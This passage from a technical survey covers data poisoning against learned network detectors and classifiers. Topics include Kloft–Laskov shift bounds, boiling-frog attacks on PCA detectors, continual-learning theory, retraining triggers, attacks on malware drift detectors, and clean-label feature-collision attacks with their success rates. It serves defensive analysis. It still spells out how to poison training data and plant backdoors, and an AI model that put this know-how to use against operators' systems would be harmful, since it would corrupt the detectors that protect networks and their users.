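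$$D_{\max} = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can shift the centre by only about 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. To move it by a distance $D$, the attacker needs a share of at least $D/(1+D)$. For the 20 exploits, the required share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2% of traffic, though Kloft and Laskov give a rounder range of 5% to 20% in their text. They simulated one of the hardest exploits, for which the formula gives a required share of 15.2%. The attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic but failed with 14%.

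The window length $n$ does not appear in the limit. It affects only how quickly the attacker gets there:

$$E(D_i) = \left[1-\left(1-\frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^i\right]\frac{\nu}{1-\nu},$$

where $i$ now counts all new points, clean and poisoned. An attacker with 5% of the traffic needs about $2.4n$ new points to reach 90% of the maximum shift. After the attack stops, the shift halves about every $0.7n$ points. Halving the window therefore halves both the time needed to shift the detector and the time it takes to recover.

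A short window gives no extra protection against a steady attack, because the maximum shift is the same as with a long one. It does help against an attacker who poisons the data and then stops, because the influence fades sooner. A long window helps against an attacker with access for a limited time, who may have to stop before the shift is large enough. It also forces the attacker to supply more poisoned points, since the number needed is proportional to $n$.

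The result depends on clean traffic staying centred on the same point. In a drifting network that point moves, and an attacker whose target lies in the same direction could let the drift do part of the work. The basic version of the model also assumes that the detector accepts every clean point. In reality, a shifted detector starts to reject some clean traffic, which then no longer pulls the centre back. Kloft and Laskov handle this by adding a limit $\alpha$ on the false-alarm rate. If false alarms exceed the limit, the detector goes back to a safe state and stops updating for a time. The maximum average shift then becomes

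$$D_{\max} = \frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}.$$

If an attacker controls 5% of the traffic and the false-alarm limit is 0.5%, the maximum rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii. Without a limit, the attacker could move the detector much faster after pushing it far enough to exclude a lot of clean traffic.

The same reasoning applies to a detector that the operator retrains from scratch in batches, as long as the old model screens the new data. In the periodic retraining that Laishram and Phoha describe, the attacker faces the same model throughout each batch. If each centre is the average of one new batch and 10% of that batch is poisoned, the total shift is 0.1 radii after the first update, 0.11 after the second and about 0.111 from then on. The attacker's influence carries over even though no parameters do, but it adds little because the poisoned share is small. If 50% of each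 batch is poisoned, the shift starts at 0.5 radii and approaches 1.

The limit on the shift therefore depends on the attacker's share of the data for one model, which can be much larger than their share of the whole network. For example, if a detector learned each cell's normal behaviour from that cell's own reports, the attacker would supply all its data on a rogue cell. Then $\nu = 1$ and there is no limit on the shift.

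### Poisoning a detector through traffic variation

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied poisoning in a more realistic network detector and developed a defence against it. The detector measures traffic across a backbone network, which carries traffic between cities or providers. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find a few patterns that account for most of the variation across the network's links, and treats these patterns as normal. It raises an alarm when a measurement contains too much traffic that the normal patterns do not explain.

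An attacker who plans to flood one route can add traffic to that route beforehand and vary its volume. A PCA-based detector may then treat variation along the route as one of the normal patterns, so the later flood leaves little unexplained traffic. The added variance grows with the square of the size of the swings, so doubling the swings quadruples it. A sudden increase might raise an alarm, so a gradual attack starts with small swings and makes them larger after each retraining, once the detector has begun to accept them.

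People often call this a boiling-frog attack, after the story of a frog that fails to notice slowly heating water. It may work less well on some detectors. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) examined online-trained autoencoders in industrial control systems, and its title suggests that they can resist the attack. Autoencoders are also common in network intrusion detection, but the result may not carry over, because industrial sensor readings obey physical constraints that network traffic does not.

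### Online and accumulative poisoning

Online learning lets an attacker choose each sample in response to the model's current state. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, treat the attack as an optimisation problem over the whole data stream. They distinguish an attacker who cares only about the final model from one who wants errors throughout training. The distinction matters for networks because a model that learns online is in use while it trains. The first attacker can wait and poison the end of the stream, so that later clean data cannot undo the effect, while the second has to start earlier and keep counteracting the clean data.

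Pang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, split the attack into a quiet preparation phase and one damaging batch. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $L_c(\theta)$ its error on clean data and $L_b(\theta)$ its error on the final poisoned batch. One training step on that batch, with step size $\eta$, changes the clean error by approximately

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_c(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_b(\theta).$$

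The step reduces the clean error if the two gradients point in similar directions and increases it if they point in opposite directions. During the preparation phase, the attacker sends samples that move $\theta$ to values where the gradients strongly oppose each other, while keeping the clean error about the same. Accuracy looks normal until the last batch arrives, when a single step causes a large drop.

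Pang and colleagues showed this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard sets of small images, in simulations of online learning and of federated learning, where many devices train a shared model and send in their parameter changes. The attack requires detailed knowledge of the model and close control over the order of training, and a phone owner who contributes a few readings to a daily O-RAN update would have neither. The attack is a more plausible threat where a serving host learns online from a stream that the attacker can dominate for a while. The result also means that an operator cannot rule out poisoning by checking that accuracy stayed level after each update.

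### Limits on learning from poisoned updates

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask when a model that keeps learning can still reach the right answer despite poisoning. They study a form of fine-tuning that penalises large changes to the old model. In update $t$, the new parameters are

$$w_t = \arg\min_{w}\left[L_t(w)+\tfrac12\,(w-w_{t-1})^{\top}H_t\,(w-w_{t-1})\right].$$

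The first term, $L_t(w)$, is the average error on the new samples. The second is a penalty for moving away from the old parameters $w_{t-1}$, and the matrix $H_t$ sets its strength in each direction. The model fits only the new data if the penalty is zero and does not change if the penalty is infinite.

For linear regression, one choice of $H_t$ in this family gives exactly the same model as training from scratch on all past data with a mild penalty on large parameters. The theory therefore also covers that kind of retraining, at least in the linear case. It does not cover retraining on a sliding window that drops old data.

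Hu and Duan classify attacks by how many updates the attacker poisons, how large the changes are and whether they have a consistent direction. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned updates grows in proportion to the total, and infrequent if it stays below a fixed number however long training continues. Poisoning every hundredth update counts as frequent. A change is unbounded if its permitted size (the mean squared change to the data) grows at least in proportion to the number of updates. A change is shifted if it pushes the data in some direction on average, and non-shifted if it averages out to zero.

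| Poisoned updates | Size of changes | Pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee of reaching the right answer |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee of reaching the right answer |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Error tends to zero if the system checks each update against the previous one |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Error tends to zero, and a specially designed penalty speeds this up |

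A one-dimensional example is enough to prove the two negative results. Suppose that the model has to learn a single number $w^*$. Each update supplies one noisy measurement of it, to which the attacker adds $\eta_t$. The penalty determines a weight $c_t$ between 0 and 1 for the old model, and the error $e_t = w_t-w^*$ evolves as

$$e_t = (1-c_t)(\eta_t+\varepsilon_t)+c_t\,e_{t-1},$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is ordinary noise. If the attacker adds the same amount $\Delta$ every time, the average error after $T$ updates is

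$$\Delta+(e_0-\Delta)\prod_{t=1}^{T}c_t.$$

If the product of the weights goes to zero, the model's starting error disappears, but the model ends up wrong by $\Delta$. With $c_t = 0.9$, for example, about 0.5% of the starting error remains after 50 updates, but the model has taken on 99.5% of the attacker's shift. If the product does not go to zero, some of the starting error always remains, even without an attack. No choice of penalty solves both problems, because a consistent shift looks the same as a genuine change in the data, and a model that can follow genuine changes will also follow the attacker's shift.

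Unbounded noise causes a different problem. The model is in effect a weighted average of its measurements, and averaging $T$ of them reduces the noise variance by a factor of at most $T$. An attacker who increases the variance in proportion to $T$ cancels this reduction, so the error never goes to zero. Averaging does work when the variance stays constant, which is why the last row of the table has a positive result.

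The impossibility result is narrower than the abstract suggests. The abstract says that no defence succeeds when an attacker poisons a linear proportion of updates, but the proof has the attacker poison every update. The proof shows that guarantees fail in some cases within one family of methods, which leaves open whether a defence must fail against an attacker who poisons a tenth of the updates. A method outside this family, such as taking the median of several updates, might withstand that attacker.

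The damage can still be small when there is no guarantee that the error goes to zero. If every tenth measurement carries a shift of $\Delta$ and the model weights them all equally, the final error is $\Delta/10$. Kloft and Laskov's limit of $\nu/(1-\nu)$ similarly shows that a steady attacker with a small share causes a small but permanent error. Hu and Duan test whether the error goes to zero over unlimited time, but an operator mostly needs to know whether it stays small enough for the network to work properly.

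The theory is also about overall accuracy, which a backdoor can leave unchanged, so a model could meet Hu and Duan's standard and still contain a backdoor. Their impossibility proof assumes that the clean data have the same distribution in every update, so guarantees can fail even without drift. Drift would make it even harder to tell an attack from a real change.

### Checking consecutive updates against each other

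For infrequent attacks, Hu and Duan propose a defence called task-to-task verification, using "task" to mean the data in one update. An update can change the model a lot either because the new data is poisoned or because clean data is correcting the effect of earlier poisoning. Rejecting every update that makes a large change would therefore block these corrections too, leaving the poisoned model in place.

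Their solution combines the two latest moves, $w_t-w_{t-1}$ and $w_{t-1}-w_{t-2}$, so that the effect of everything before them cancels out. In the one-dimensional case with a constant weight $c$, the score reduces to

$$d_t = \frac{\left|(w_t-w_{t-1})-c\,(w_{t-1}-w_{t-2})\right|}{1-c}.$$

This equals the difference between the values that the two latest data sets would give on their own. Suppose the right value is 0, $c = 0.5$, and earlier poisoning has left the model at 8. Two clean updates move it to 4 and then to 2. These moves are large, but the score is 0 because both clean data sets give a value of 0. If a poisoned data set then gives a value of 10, the model moves from 2 to 6 and the score rises to 10.

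A score that is too high doesn't show which of the two updates caused it, so the system discards both and goes back to the model from before them. With a suitable threshold and penalty, Hu and Duan prove that the final error is at most of the order of $K^2/(\epsilon T)$, where $K$ is the number of poisoned updates, $T$ is the total number of updates and $\epsilon$ is the accepted chance of a false alarm at any point. With ten poisoned updates instead of one, reaching the same bound therefore takes about a hundred times as many updates in total. The proof covers only linear regression in which the attacker changes the labels but not the inputs.

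They tested the check on two image sets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each divided into 100 updates of 500 images. The attacker poisoned ten of the updates. For CIFAR-100, a large pretrained network turned each image into 768 numbers, and they trained only a final linear layer on those numbers. For CIFAR-10, they trained a smaller network from scratch. The check detected all ten attacks in both tests, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed close to that of an unattacked model. However, the CIFAR-100 attack was crude because it added 10 to all 768 numbers in each poisoned sample. An attacker trying to avoid detection would probably make smaller changes.

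In the same experiments, one comparison method stored five or ten past images per class and mixed them with each new batch. It resisted the ten shifted attacks better than ordinary penalised fine-tuning, which Hu and Duan attribute to the clean stored images. When the attacker could add carefully chosen noise to every update, the method did much worse than the penalised methods. These results come from image data, but they fit the poison-share calculation, in which old data dilute an occasional attack much better than a steady one.

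Gradual poisoning would probably get past the check. Because the score compares neighbouring updates, an attacker who increases the shift a little each time keeps every difference small. In the one-dimensional example, 100 updates that each add 0.1 produce a total shift of 10, while the score, apart from noise, never exceeds 0.1. The guarantee assumes a fixed number of poisoned updates, so it is consistent with this example but does not cover the patient attacker that Kloft and Laskov analyse.

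A sudden but lasting change could also pass the check after one alarm. The procedure apparently needs two new updates before it can compare again, and if both contain the same shift, the score is close to zero. The check would handle a real change in the network, such as the new cell on Yu and colleagues' testbed, in the same way. It would discard the last update from before the change and the first one after it, then accept the ones that follow.

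## Deciding when to retrain

An operator can retrain at fixed times, when the model's accuracy drops, or when the incoming data start to look different. The choice affects how long an outdated model stays in service. It also affects whether outsiders can influence when an update happens and which samples go into it.

### Schedules and triggers

Under a fixed schedule, the system trains a new version of the model on the current training window at set times and deploys it. Outsiders cannot change the schedule, but they may be able to work it out and send poisoned samples shortly before retraining.

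With a performance trigger, the system records the model's usual error and starts an update when the error on recent data rises above a set limit. Measuring that error requires knowing the correct outputs. A performance trigger would suit Fugu, the video system on Puffer, because Fugu's predictions can be checked within seconds, as each chunk arrives. It suits intrusion detectors much less well, because their alarms often go unconfirmed and an unnoticed attack adds nothing to the measured error.

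A drift-detector trigger compares new inputs with the training data, so it needs no labels and can react before any arrive. The detector scores each sample by how unusual it is, and the system retrains when enough samples score above a limit. Yu and colleagues' similarity score on the O-RAN testbed could be used this way. However, a drift-detector trigger also reacts to harmless changes, and it misses a change in the correct outputs if the inputs look the same as before.

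Drift detectors can also choose the training data. An analyst labels the most unusual samples, and the operator adds them to the training set.

### How an attacker could influence an update

The possibilities in this table follow from how the triggers work, not from experiments.

| Trigger | Provoking an update | Delaying an update |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Not possible through data | Not possible through data |
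| Performance | Cause large errors on the attacker's own connections | Send many easy samples, which lower the average error |
| Drift detector | Send unusual inputs | Change behaviour slowly, or get unusual samples into the data that define "normal" |

An attacker might provoke an update so that the model trains on poisoned samples before the operator removes them. Poisoned samples could also make up a larger than normal share of the training data at that moment. If 500 unusual samples from an attacker trigger an update and the operator fine-tunes on the latest 2,000 samples, the attacker controls 25% of the data. Repeated false triggers could also lead the operator to raise the threshold for retraining, which would delay updates that the network needs.

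Delaying retraining helps an attacker who has already found inputs that fool the current model. In Aizikovich and colleagues' simulation, for example, the rogue cell relied on a substitute for the network's quality predictor. Such a substitute may become less accurate each time the operator replaces the predictor.

An attacker who wants particular samples in the training set has to make them look useful to the system that selects them. If the system favours unusual samples, the attacker sends unusual ones. If it favours samples the model gets wrong, the attacker can send inputs whose outcomes contradict the model's predictions.

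### Attacks on malware drift detectors

In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked a classifier and a drift detector together. They studied malware, not network traffic. The classifier was a small neural network that used features that can be read without running the program. They used 22,306 Windows programs from the Bodmas data set for the initial training and 6,212 later ones as new arrivals. They also used 45,489 Android apps from Androzoo for training and 4,103 as new arrivals.

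They tested two drift detectors. CADE uses an autoencoder that turns each program into a short list of numbers, with programs of the same class close together and the two classes far apart. Let $d_i$ be a program's distance from the centre of class $i$ and $\tilde d_i$ the median distance for that class's training samples. With a fixed constant $b$, the drift score is

$$\min_i \frac{|d_i-\tilde d_i|}{b\,\tilde d_i}.$$

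A high score means that the program fits neither class.

Transcendent draws a boundary between the two classes, using the internal representation of either the classifier or an autoencoder. It treats a program as typical of a class if the program lies far from the boundary on that class's side. Let $p_i$ be the share of training samples in class $i$ that are at least as atypical of that class as the new program. If the predicted class is $i$ and the other class is $j$, the score is $p_i(1-p_j)$, and a low score indicates drift.

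The operator sends the $k$ most drifted new samples to an analyst, who blocks any malware among them. An attack succeeds only if the classifier calls the malware benign and the detector does not rank it in the top $k$. In most experiments $k$ was 500, or about 8% of the new Bodmas programs and 12% of the new Androzoo apps. The operator also adds the most drifted samples to the initial training data and retrains both models from scratch.

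The attacker knows 10% of the initial training programs and uses them to build substitute models, which are then used to compute one set of feature changes that makes malware look benign. Adding these changes to malware is an evasion attack. To poison the training data, the attacker also adds them to harmless programs, which keep their correct "benign" labels, so the changes become a backdoor trigger.

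Yang and colleagues first balanced the training sets by repeating malware samples. To isolate the effect of poisoning, they then added only poisoned samples for retraining, 100 to 1,000 for Bodmas and 500 to 4,000 for Androzoo. If the balancing made the classes equal in size, poisoned samples made up about 0.3% to 2.8% of the Bodmas training set and 0.6% to 4.7% of the Androzoo one.

The table shows the attack success rate against the classifier alone when the attack uses changes computed on a substitute classifier. The poisoned models were trained with the largest number of poisoned samples.

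| Data set and permitted change | Original model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Bodmas, small (0.25) | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Bodmas, large (1) | 100% | 100% |
| Androzoo, 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Androzoo, 500 features | 98.9% | 99.98% |

Poisoning helped most when the attacker could make only small changes. Large changes fooled the original classifier almost every time, so a high success rate after poisoning is weak evidence that the poisoning helped.

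Adding more poison sometimes made the attack less successful against the classifier and an autoencoder-based drift detector together. Yang and colleagues show these combined success rates only in graphs. Their explanation is that an autoencoder must keep its training samples distinguishable to reproduce them, and the space near the centre of the benign class is limited. When many poisoned samples crowd into that space, the autoencoder learns to place programs with the trigger further out, so the attacker's malware, which carries the trigger, looks drifted.

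Their distance measurements partly support this. With the smaller autoencoder on Bodmas, and with changes computed on a substitute of the same size, the average distance of the attacker's samples from the benign centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the poison count rose from 100 to 1,000. With a larger autoencoder, the distance rose similarly on Androzoo but not on Bodmas.

Larger changes could also backfire in evasion attacks on CADE, because extreme feature values made the malware unlike anything in the training data. Larger changes often worked better against Transcendent, because it treats a program far from the boundary as typical, even if the program is also far from both class centres.

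### What carries over to network detection

Network operators also use autoencoders and need to choose samples for analysts to label, so their attackers could face the same conflict between fooling a classifier and avoiding a drift detector. This conflict offers only limited protection, because an attacker can send fewer poisoned samples. On Bodmas, 100 were enough for an 87% to 100% success rate against the classifier, depending on the substitute model.

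The details may differ for network traffic. The attacker in Yang and colleagues' study could only increase feature values, to keep the malware working, whereas a phone can report a signal as stronger or weaker than it is. Yang and colleagues also assumed that a person checked every sample added to the training set and labelled it correctly, but an operator who treats a whole recording period as clean has no such check.

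An attacker could also exploit the fixed inspection budget by filling the analyst's list with strange but harmless traffic, so that the malicious traffic falls below the cut-off. Yang and colleagues did not test this, because they calculated the cut-off from unaltered arrivals. They also did not test attempts to provoke or delay an update, and they did not follow the models through further updates.

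### What daily retraining achieved on Puffer

Daily retraining brought Fugu little measurable benefit. *Learning in situ* suggests that Puffer's viewers may not have changed much, or that newer data add little once a model has been trained on enough data. Fugu's developers still expected its older versions to become outdated eventually.

On Puffer, a model last trained in February 2019 was still streaming video from October 2022 to July 2023, and it stalled for only 0.24% of the time. This low figure does not show that daily retraining would have been useless, because Puffer stopped running the daily-retrained version 17 days into this period.

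Each daily run took about six hours on a 48-core server. If each run used all the cores throughout, retraining took about 105,000 core-hours a year.

According to Dietmüller and colleagues, each daily update used one million random samples from the previous two weeks. About 130,000 came from the latest day, and each earlier day contributed about 10% fewer than the day after it. An attacker who supplied 1% of one day's samples would have supplied about 0.13% of the next training set and 0.03% of the last one that included that day. As with any sliding window, this dilution helps only against a brief attack.

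### Retraining when the data cover something new

Dietmüller and colleagues' alternative, Memento, chooses the training samples and decides whether retraining is likely to help. It keeps up to one million samples in memory, and each day it combines them with the new arrivals and groups them all into batches of 256 with similar outcomes and predictions. It then estimates each batch's density, meaning how many similar batches there are, and discards batches at random until the rest fit in memory. Memento is much more likely to discard dense batches, so samples from rare kinds of connection tend to stay.

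To decide whether to retrain, Memento compares the current memory $B$ with the memory $B'$ used for the last training run. If $\rho_B(b)$ is the density around batch $b$ in memory $B$, the relative increase in coverage is

$$\frac{\sum_{b\in B}\max\left(\rho_B(b)-\rho_{B'}(b),\,0\right)}{\sum_{b\in B}\rho_B(b)}.$$

The published formula has "min" instead of "max", but "min" would never give a positive result and does not match the description. Memento retrains when the value reaches 0.1.

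In its 292-day deployment on Puffer, Memento retrained four times in the first eight days and three times in the following nine months. Video stalled for 0.2% of streaming time, which was 14% less than with the February 2019 version (calculated before rounding), and picture quality was about 0.14% worse. The results varied a lot from day to day. Dietmüller and colleagues say the reduction in stalling was 3.5 times what daily retraining had achieved, but the two figures come from different periods.

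Like the coverage rule, a rule based on the model's error was an effective trigger for retraining in tests on recorded Puffer data, as long as Memento selected the samples. This suggests that much of the benefit came from better samples, so an operator could combine Memento's selection with a fixed retraining schedule.

Memento's effect on poisoning is mixed. If an attacker sends many similar samples, Memento discards most of them because they form a dense group. It is more likely to keep a small, unusual group, possibly through several updates. A single unusual connection would probably not trigger an update, but a large and varied group might, because a tenth of the estimated coverage has to be new.

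Memento's random discarding also removes some rare batches, which keeps noise from building up. A version that always discarded the densest batch kept collecting noise and retrained 14 times. Random discarding is designed to protect against random noise, however, and an attacker can replace discarded samples by sending more.

After its first eight days, Memento went about three months between updates on average, so a poisoned model could serve users for that long.

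### Moving the boundary without retraining the model

A detector can also adapt without changing its main model. In *IDSMorph*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2026) train two encoders, which are neural networks that turn traffic into lists of numbers. The encoders then stay fixed, and only the boundary between normal and suspicious traffic changes.

For each service, such as a website, the system groups similar connections from a recent period and treats the centre of the largest group as normal. It builds similar reference points for groups of related services, for the clients using one service, and for clients' behaviour across all services. The system raises an alarm if a connection is too far from any of these points.

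Fu and colleagues report that the system lost very little accuracy when moved to a different network, though they give the maximum loss as 0.12 points of F1 score in one part of the paper and 1 point in another. Other detectors lost 55.43 points on average. When Fu and colleagues periodically fine-tuned those detectors on data from short observation periods, their scores still fell by 33.13 points overall. They attribute this drop to the small amount of data in each period, so frequent fine-tuning can be unreliable even without an attacker.

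The reference traffic has no labels, and an attacker could manipulate it. Fu and colleagues assume that the attacker controls fewer than half of the devices, but this does not guarantee that normal traffic forms the largest group. Because the service boundaries group connections rather than devices, one device could dominate a rarely used service by opening many connections to it. Even without a majority of connections, the attacker's group could be the largest if normal connections to the service fall into several smaller groups. The other reference points provide some protection, because traffic that matches a corrupted reference point can still be too far from the rest.

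The update rule may help a patient attacker. The system stores past centres and tests whether they vary around a stable level. If they do, it uses them to smooth the new centre; otherwise, it adopts the new centre directly. A steady shift caused by an attacker could look like a lasting change in the service, so the system might accept it without smoothing. Fu and colleagues acknowledge sustained poisoning and coordinated imitation across services as limitations.

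Fu and colleagues deployed the system in a research organisation for a month. It achieved an F1 score of 0.9999 against real attacks by a red team (testers hired or assigned to act as attackers), but malicious or anomalous traffic made up less than 0.0005% of the total. They also write that attack times and target addresses were "excluded from decision boundary construction", which could mean that they removed the attack traffic from the reference data or only that the system did not see the labels. The test therefore shows that the system detects rare attacks well, but not that it can resist an attacker who tries to change what counts as normal.

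### The cost of an update

Fine-tuning often takes fewer resources than training from scratch, but the saving depends on the model and on what fine-tuning replaces. In *High-Fidelity Cellular Network Control-Plane Traffic Generation without Domain Knowledge*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured the saving for two generators of artificial mobile-network traffic. These generators imitate the signalling messages that phones exchange with the network, for example to open a connection. They are used to test networks, not to control them.

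Kong and colleagues built a separate model for each of six consecutive hours. They trained the first from scratch and made each later model by adapting the previous hour's model. They call this transfer learning, but it is fine-tuning in the sense used here. They compared their generator, CPT-GPT, with an older one, NetShare, on the same type of graphics processor.

| Training task | CPT-GPT | NetShare |
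|---|---|---|
| One-hour model from scratch | 21.81 minutes | 43.08 minutes |
| Adapting it to another hour, on average | 9.06 minutes | 30.41 minutes |
| Six hourly models by adaptation | 67.12 minutes | 195.12 minutes |
| One six-hour model from scratch | 104.40 minutes | 108.36 minutes |

Fine-tuning a CPT-GPT model took 58% less time than training one from scratch on an hour of data. For NetShare, fine-tuning took 29% less time, but the six fine-tuned models took longer in total than one model trained on all six hours. Fine-tuning had no clear effect on quality. For CPT-GPT, the share of generated message sequences that broke the network's rules rose from 0.4% to 1%, but some other measures improved.

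These savings matter less when collecting data takes longer than training, which may have been true on Yu and colleagues' O-RAN testbed. Adapting one hour's model to the next hour could also spread poisoning, because the first hour's data influenced the starting parameters of all five later models.

### Stale models and poisoned updates

Models in a network that changes quickly need retraining, even though retraining can expose them to poisoned data. In *Managing Networked IoT Assets Using Practical and Scalable Traffic Inference*, Pashamokhtari (2023) studied models that identify smart devices from their traffic, using more than six million records from 12 homes. Models trained for individual homes became less accurate over time and also did worse in other homes.

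A simple calculation shows how the costs pull in opposite directions. Suppose that an outdated model causes $s$ more units of harm per day for each day since its last update, and that each update costs $c$, including computing and any one-off harm from poisoning. If the operator retrains every $\tau$ days, the average daily cost is

$$\frac{s\tau}{2}+\frac{c}{\tau},$$

which is lowest when $\tau=\sqrt{2c/s}$. If $s=1$ and $c=50$, the best interval is ten days. If the network changes a quarter as fast, it is 20 days. On Puffer $s$ seems to have been close to zero, so daily retraining was hard to justify.

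Here $c$ covers only one-off harm from poisoning. If fine-tuning carries the effects of poisoning into later models, each update does more harm on average, so the best interval between updates is longer.

Networks often change suddenly, so a constant retraining interval may not suit them. An operator could instead use a trigger, with a minimum and a maximum time between updates. The minimum would limit how often an attacker could provoke retraining, and the maximum how long an attacker could delay it. Staff should be able to override the minimum when they reconfigure the network, because they know about the change in advance and can plan the update without relying on a signal that outsiders can influence.

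## Retraining from scratch and fine-tuning on the same poisoned data

An operator whose new data is partly poisoned can use it to train a new model or to fine-tune an existing one. The choice matters even within a single update, because an attacker who knows the existing model can design poisoned samples for it. In image experiments, such samples worked very well when most of the model was frozen, but usually failed when researchers trained the model from scratch. Other attacks also work against training from scratch, and starting from a clean pretrained model protects better against ordinary labelling mistakes than training from scratch does.

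### Feature collision

In a neural network that classifies inputs, the early layers turn an input into a list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer uses them to choose a class. In a common type of transfer learning, the operator freezes the early layers and trains only the last one. Anyone with a copy of the frozen layers can then calculate the features that the operator's model will give any input.

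Feature collision exploits this. The attacker chooses a target $t$, which is an input that the model should misclassify, and a base $b$, which is an ordinary input from the class that the attacker wants the target to get. The attacker then looks for a poisoned sample $p$ that resembles the base but has almost the same features as the target:

$$p = \arg\min_{x}\left[\lVert f(x)-f(t)\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert x-b\rVert^2\right].$$

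Here $f(x)$ is the list of features for input $x$. The first term is small when the features match the target's, the second is small when $x$ resembles the base, and $\beta$ sets their relative weight. An honest labeller gives $p$ the base's class, so this is a clean-label attack. A classifier that learns this label will probably give the target the same class. The attacker does not need to alter the target, so there is no trigger.

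For example, suppose each input has two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the frozen layers combine them into one feature, $f(x) = x_1 + 10x_2$. The benign training samples are at $(0, 0)$, and the malicious ones are at $(12, 0)$ and further along the $x_1$ axis. The classifier puts its threshold at 6, halfway between the closest features of the two classes. The attacker wants the model to accept a malicious input at $(10, 0)$.

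With the base at $(0, 0)$ and $\beta = 1$, the best poisoned sample is at about $(0.10, 0.98)$. It is close to the base, but its feature value is 9.9, almost the same as the target's. Because its label is "benign", the threshold moves to about 10.95, and the target is now classified as benign.

If training can also change the weight on $x_2$, it can separate the two inputs again:

| Weight on $x_2$ | Poisoned sample's feature | Target's feature | Threshold | Target's class |
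|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (frozen) | 9.9 | 10 | 10.95 | Benign |
| 5 | 5.0 | 10 | 8.5 | Malicious |
| 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 6.05 | Malicious |

The attack fails once the weight falls below about 8. Fine-tuning all the layers starts with a weight of 10, so a short training run may not lower it enough. Training from scratch starts with a random weight, which may never reach the value the attacker designed the sample for.

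### One poisoned image against frozen layers

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, tested feature collision on a large image network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They froze every layer except the last and trained that layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each. The attack used one poisoned photograph and succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%.

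The small training set helped the attacker, because the last layer had 2,048 trainable weights and only 1,801 training photographs to fit. It could therefore fit every label exactly, including the poisoned one. With the same features and a million samples, the layer could not fit every label so easily, and one poisoned sample might not be enough for the attack to work.

A second experiment trained all the layers of a smaller network on CIFAR-10. The paper calls this "end-to-end training", but the network started from parameters already trained on the same images, so it was fine-tuning, not training from scratch. In the case examined closely, a single poisoned image failed for the reason shown in the two-dimensional example. The early layers changed, and the poisoned image's features moved back towards the base class while the target's features did not move.

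To overcome this, the attacker needed about 50 poisoned images made from different base images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in. The attack then made the model classify a target bird as a dog about 60% of the time. It made the model classify a target airplane as a frog 53% of the time when targets were random and 70% of the time when they were already hard for it to classify.

Fine-tuning all the layers was therefore much harder to poison than training one layer. However, the two experiments used different networks and data sets, so the difference may not be entirely due to the update method.

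### Frozen layers compared with training from scratch

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, compared attacks on models with frozen layers and attacks on models trained from scratch under more consistent conditions. They let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, chose targets at random and ran most tests 100 times.

The transfer-learning tests on CIFAR-10 froze the early layers of a network trained on CIFAR-100 and trained a new last layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. The from-scratch tests used 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, so the poison share was 1% in both cases. Tests on TinyImageNet, which has more classes, used 250 poisoned images in each case.

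The table shows attack success rates in percent. "Known" means the attacker had the exact frozen layers, and "unknown" means the operator used a different type of network.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, frozen, known | CIFAR-10, frozen, unknown | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, frozen, known | TinyImageNet, frozen, unknown | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.33 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
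| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.67 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.33 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.67 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two polytope attacks extend feature collision by surrounding the target with several poisoned samples in feature space. The bullseye version also keeps the target near their centre.

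On CIFAR-10, every attack was less successful against training from scratch than against fine-tuning with frozen layers. But the frozen layers were vulnerable mostly because the attacker knew them. When the attacker did not know them, the success rate of the bullseye attack dropped from 85% to 8.5%, compared with 2.33% against training from scratch. Keeping the starting model secret may protect an operator almost as well as retraining from scratch, at least against these attacks.

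Keeping a model secret protects it less if the attacker can prepare for several possible networks at once. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu et al., 2019) presents the convex polytope attack, designed for attackers who do not know the victim's model. In the benchmark, designing feature-collision samples on several networks raised the success rate against unknown networks from 17% to 69%, though the attacker poisoned 250 of the 2,500 images in that test.

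Training from scratch also did not reliably protect the model on TinyImageNet, where the bullseye attack succeeded 44% of the time. The attacker knew which type of neural network the operator would train, but not its random starting parameters.

With little data, training from scratch gives much lower accuracy than reusing pretrained layers. On 2,500 clean images, the 18-layer network ResNet-18 reached about 60% accuracy from scratch and 80% with frozen layers pretrained on CIFAR-100. The benchmark therefore used 50,000 images for training from scratch, so the two methods differ in the number of samples as well as the starting point.

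Other details of the experiment can matter as much as the update method. Schwarzschild and colleagues reran the *Poison Frogs* attack on full fine-tuning, and it succeeded 92% of the time. They then changed one condition at a time. Success fell to 16% when they pretrained the model on different images, to 7% when they limited the pixel changes to 8, and to 4% when they used ResNet-18. A single success rate from an image experiment is therefore weak evidence of how easily an attacker could poison a particular model in a communication network.

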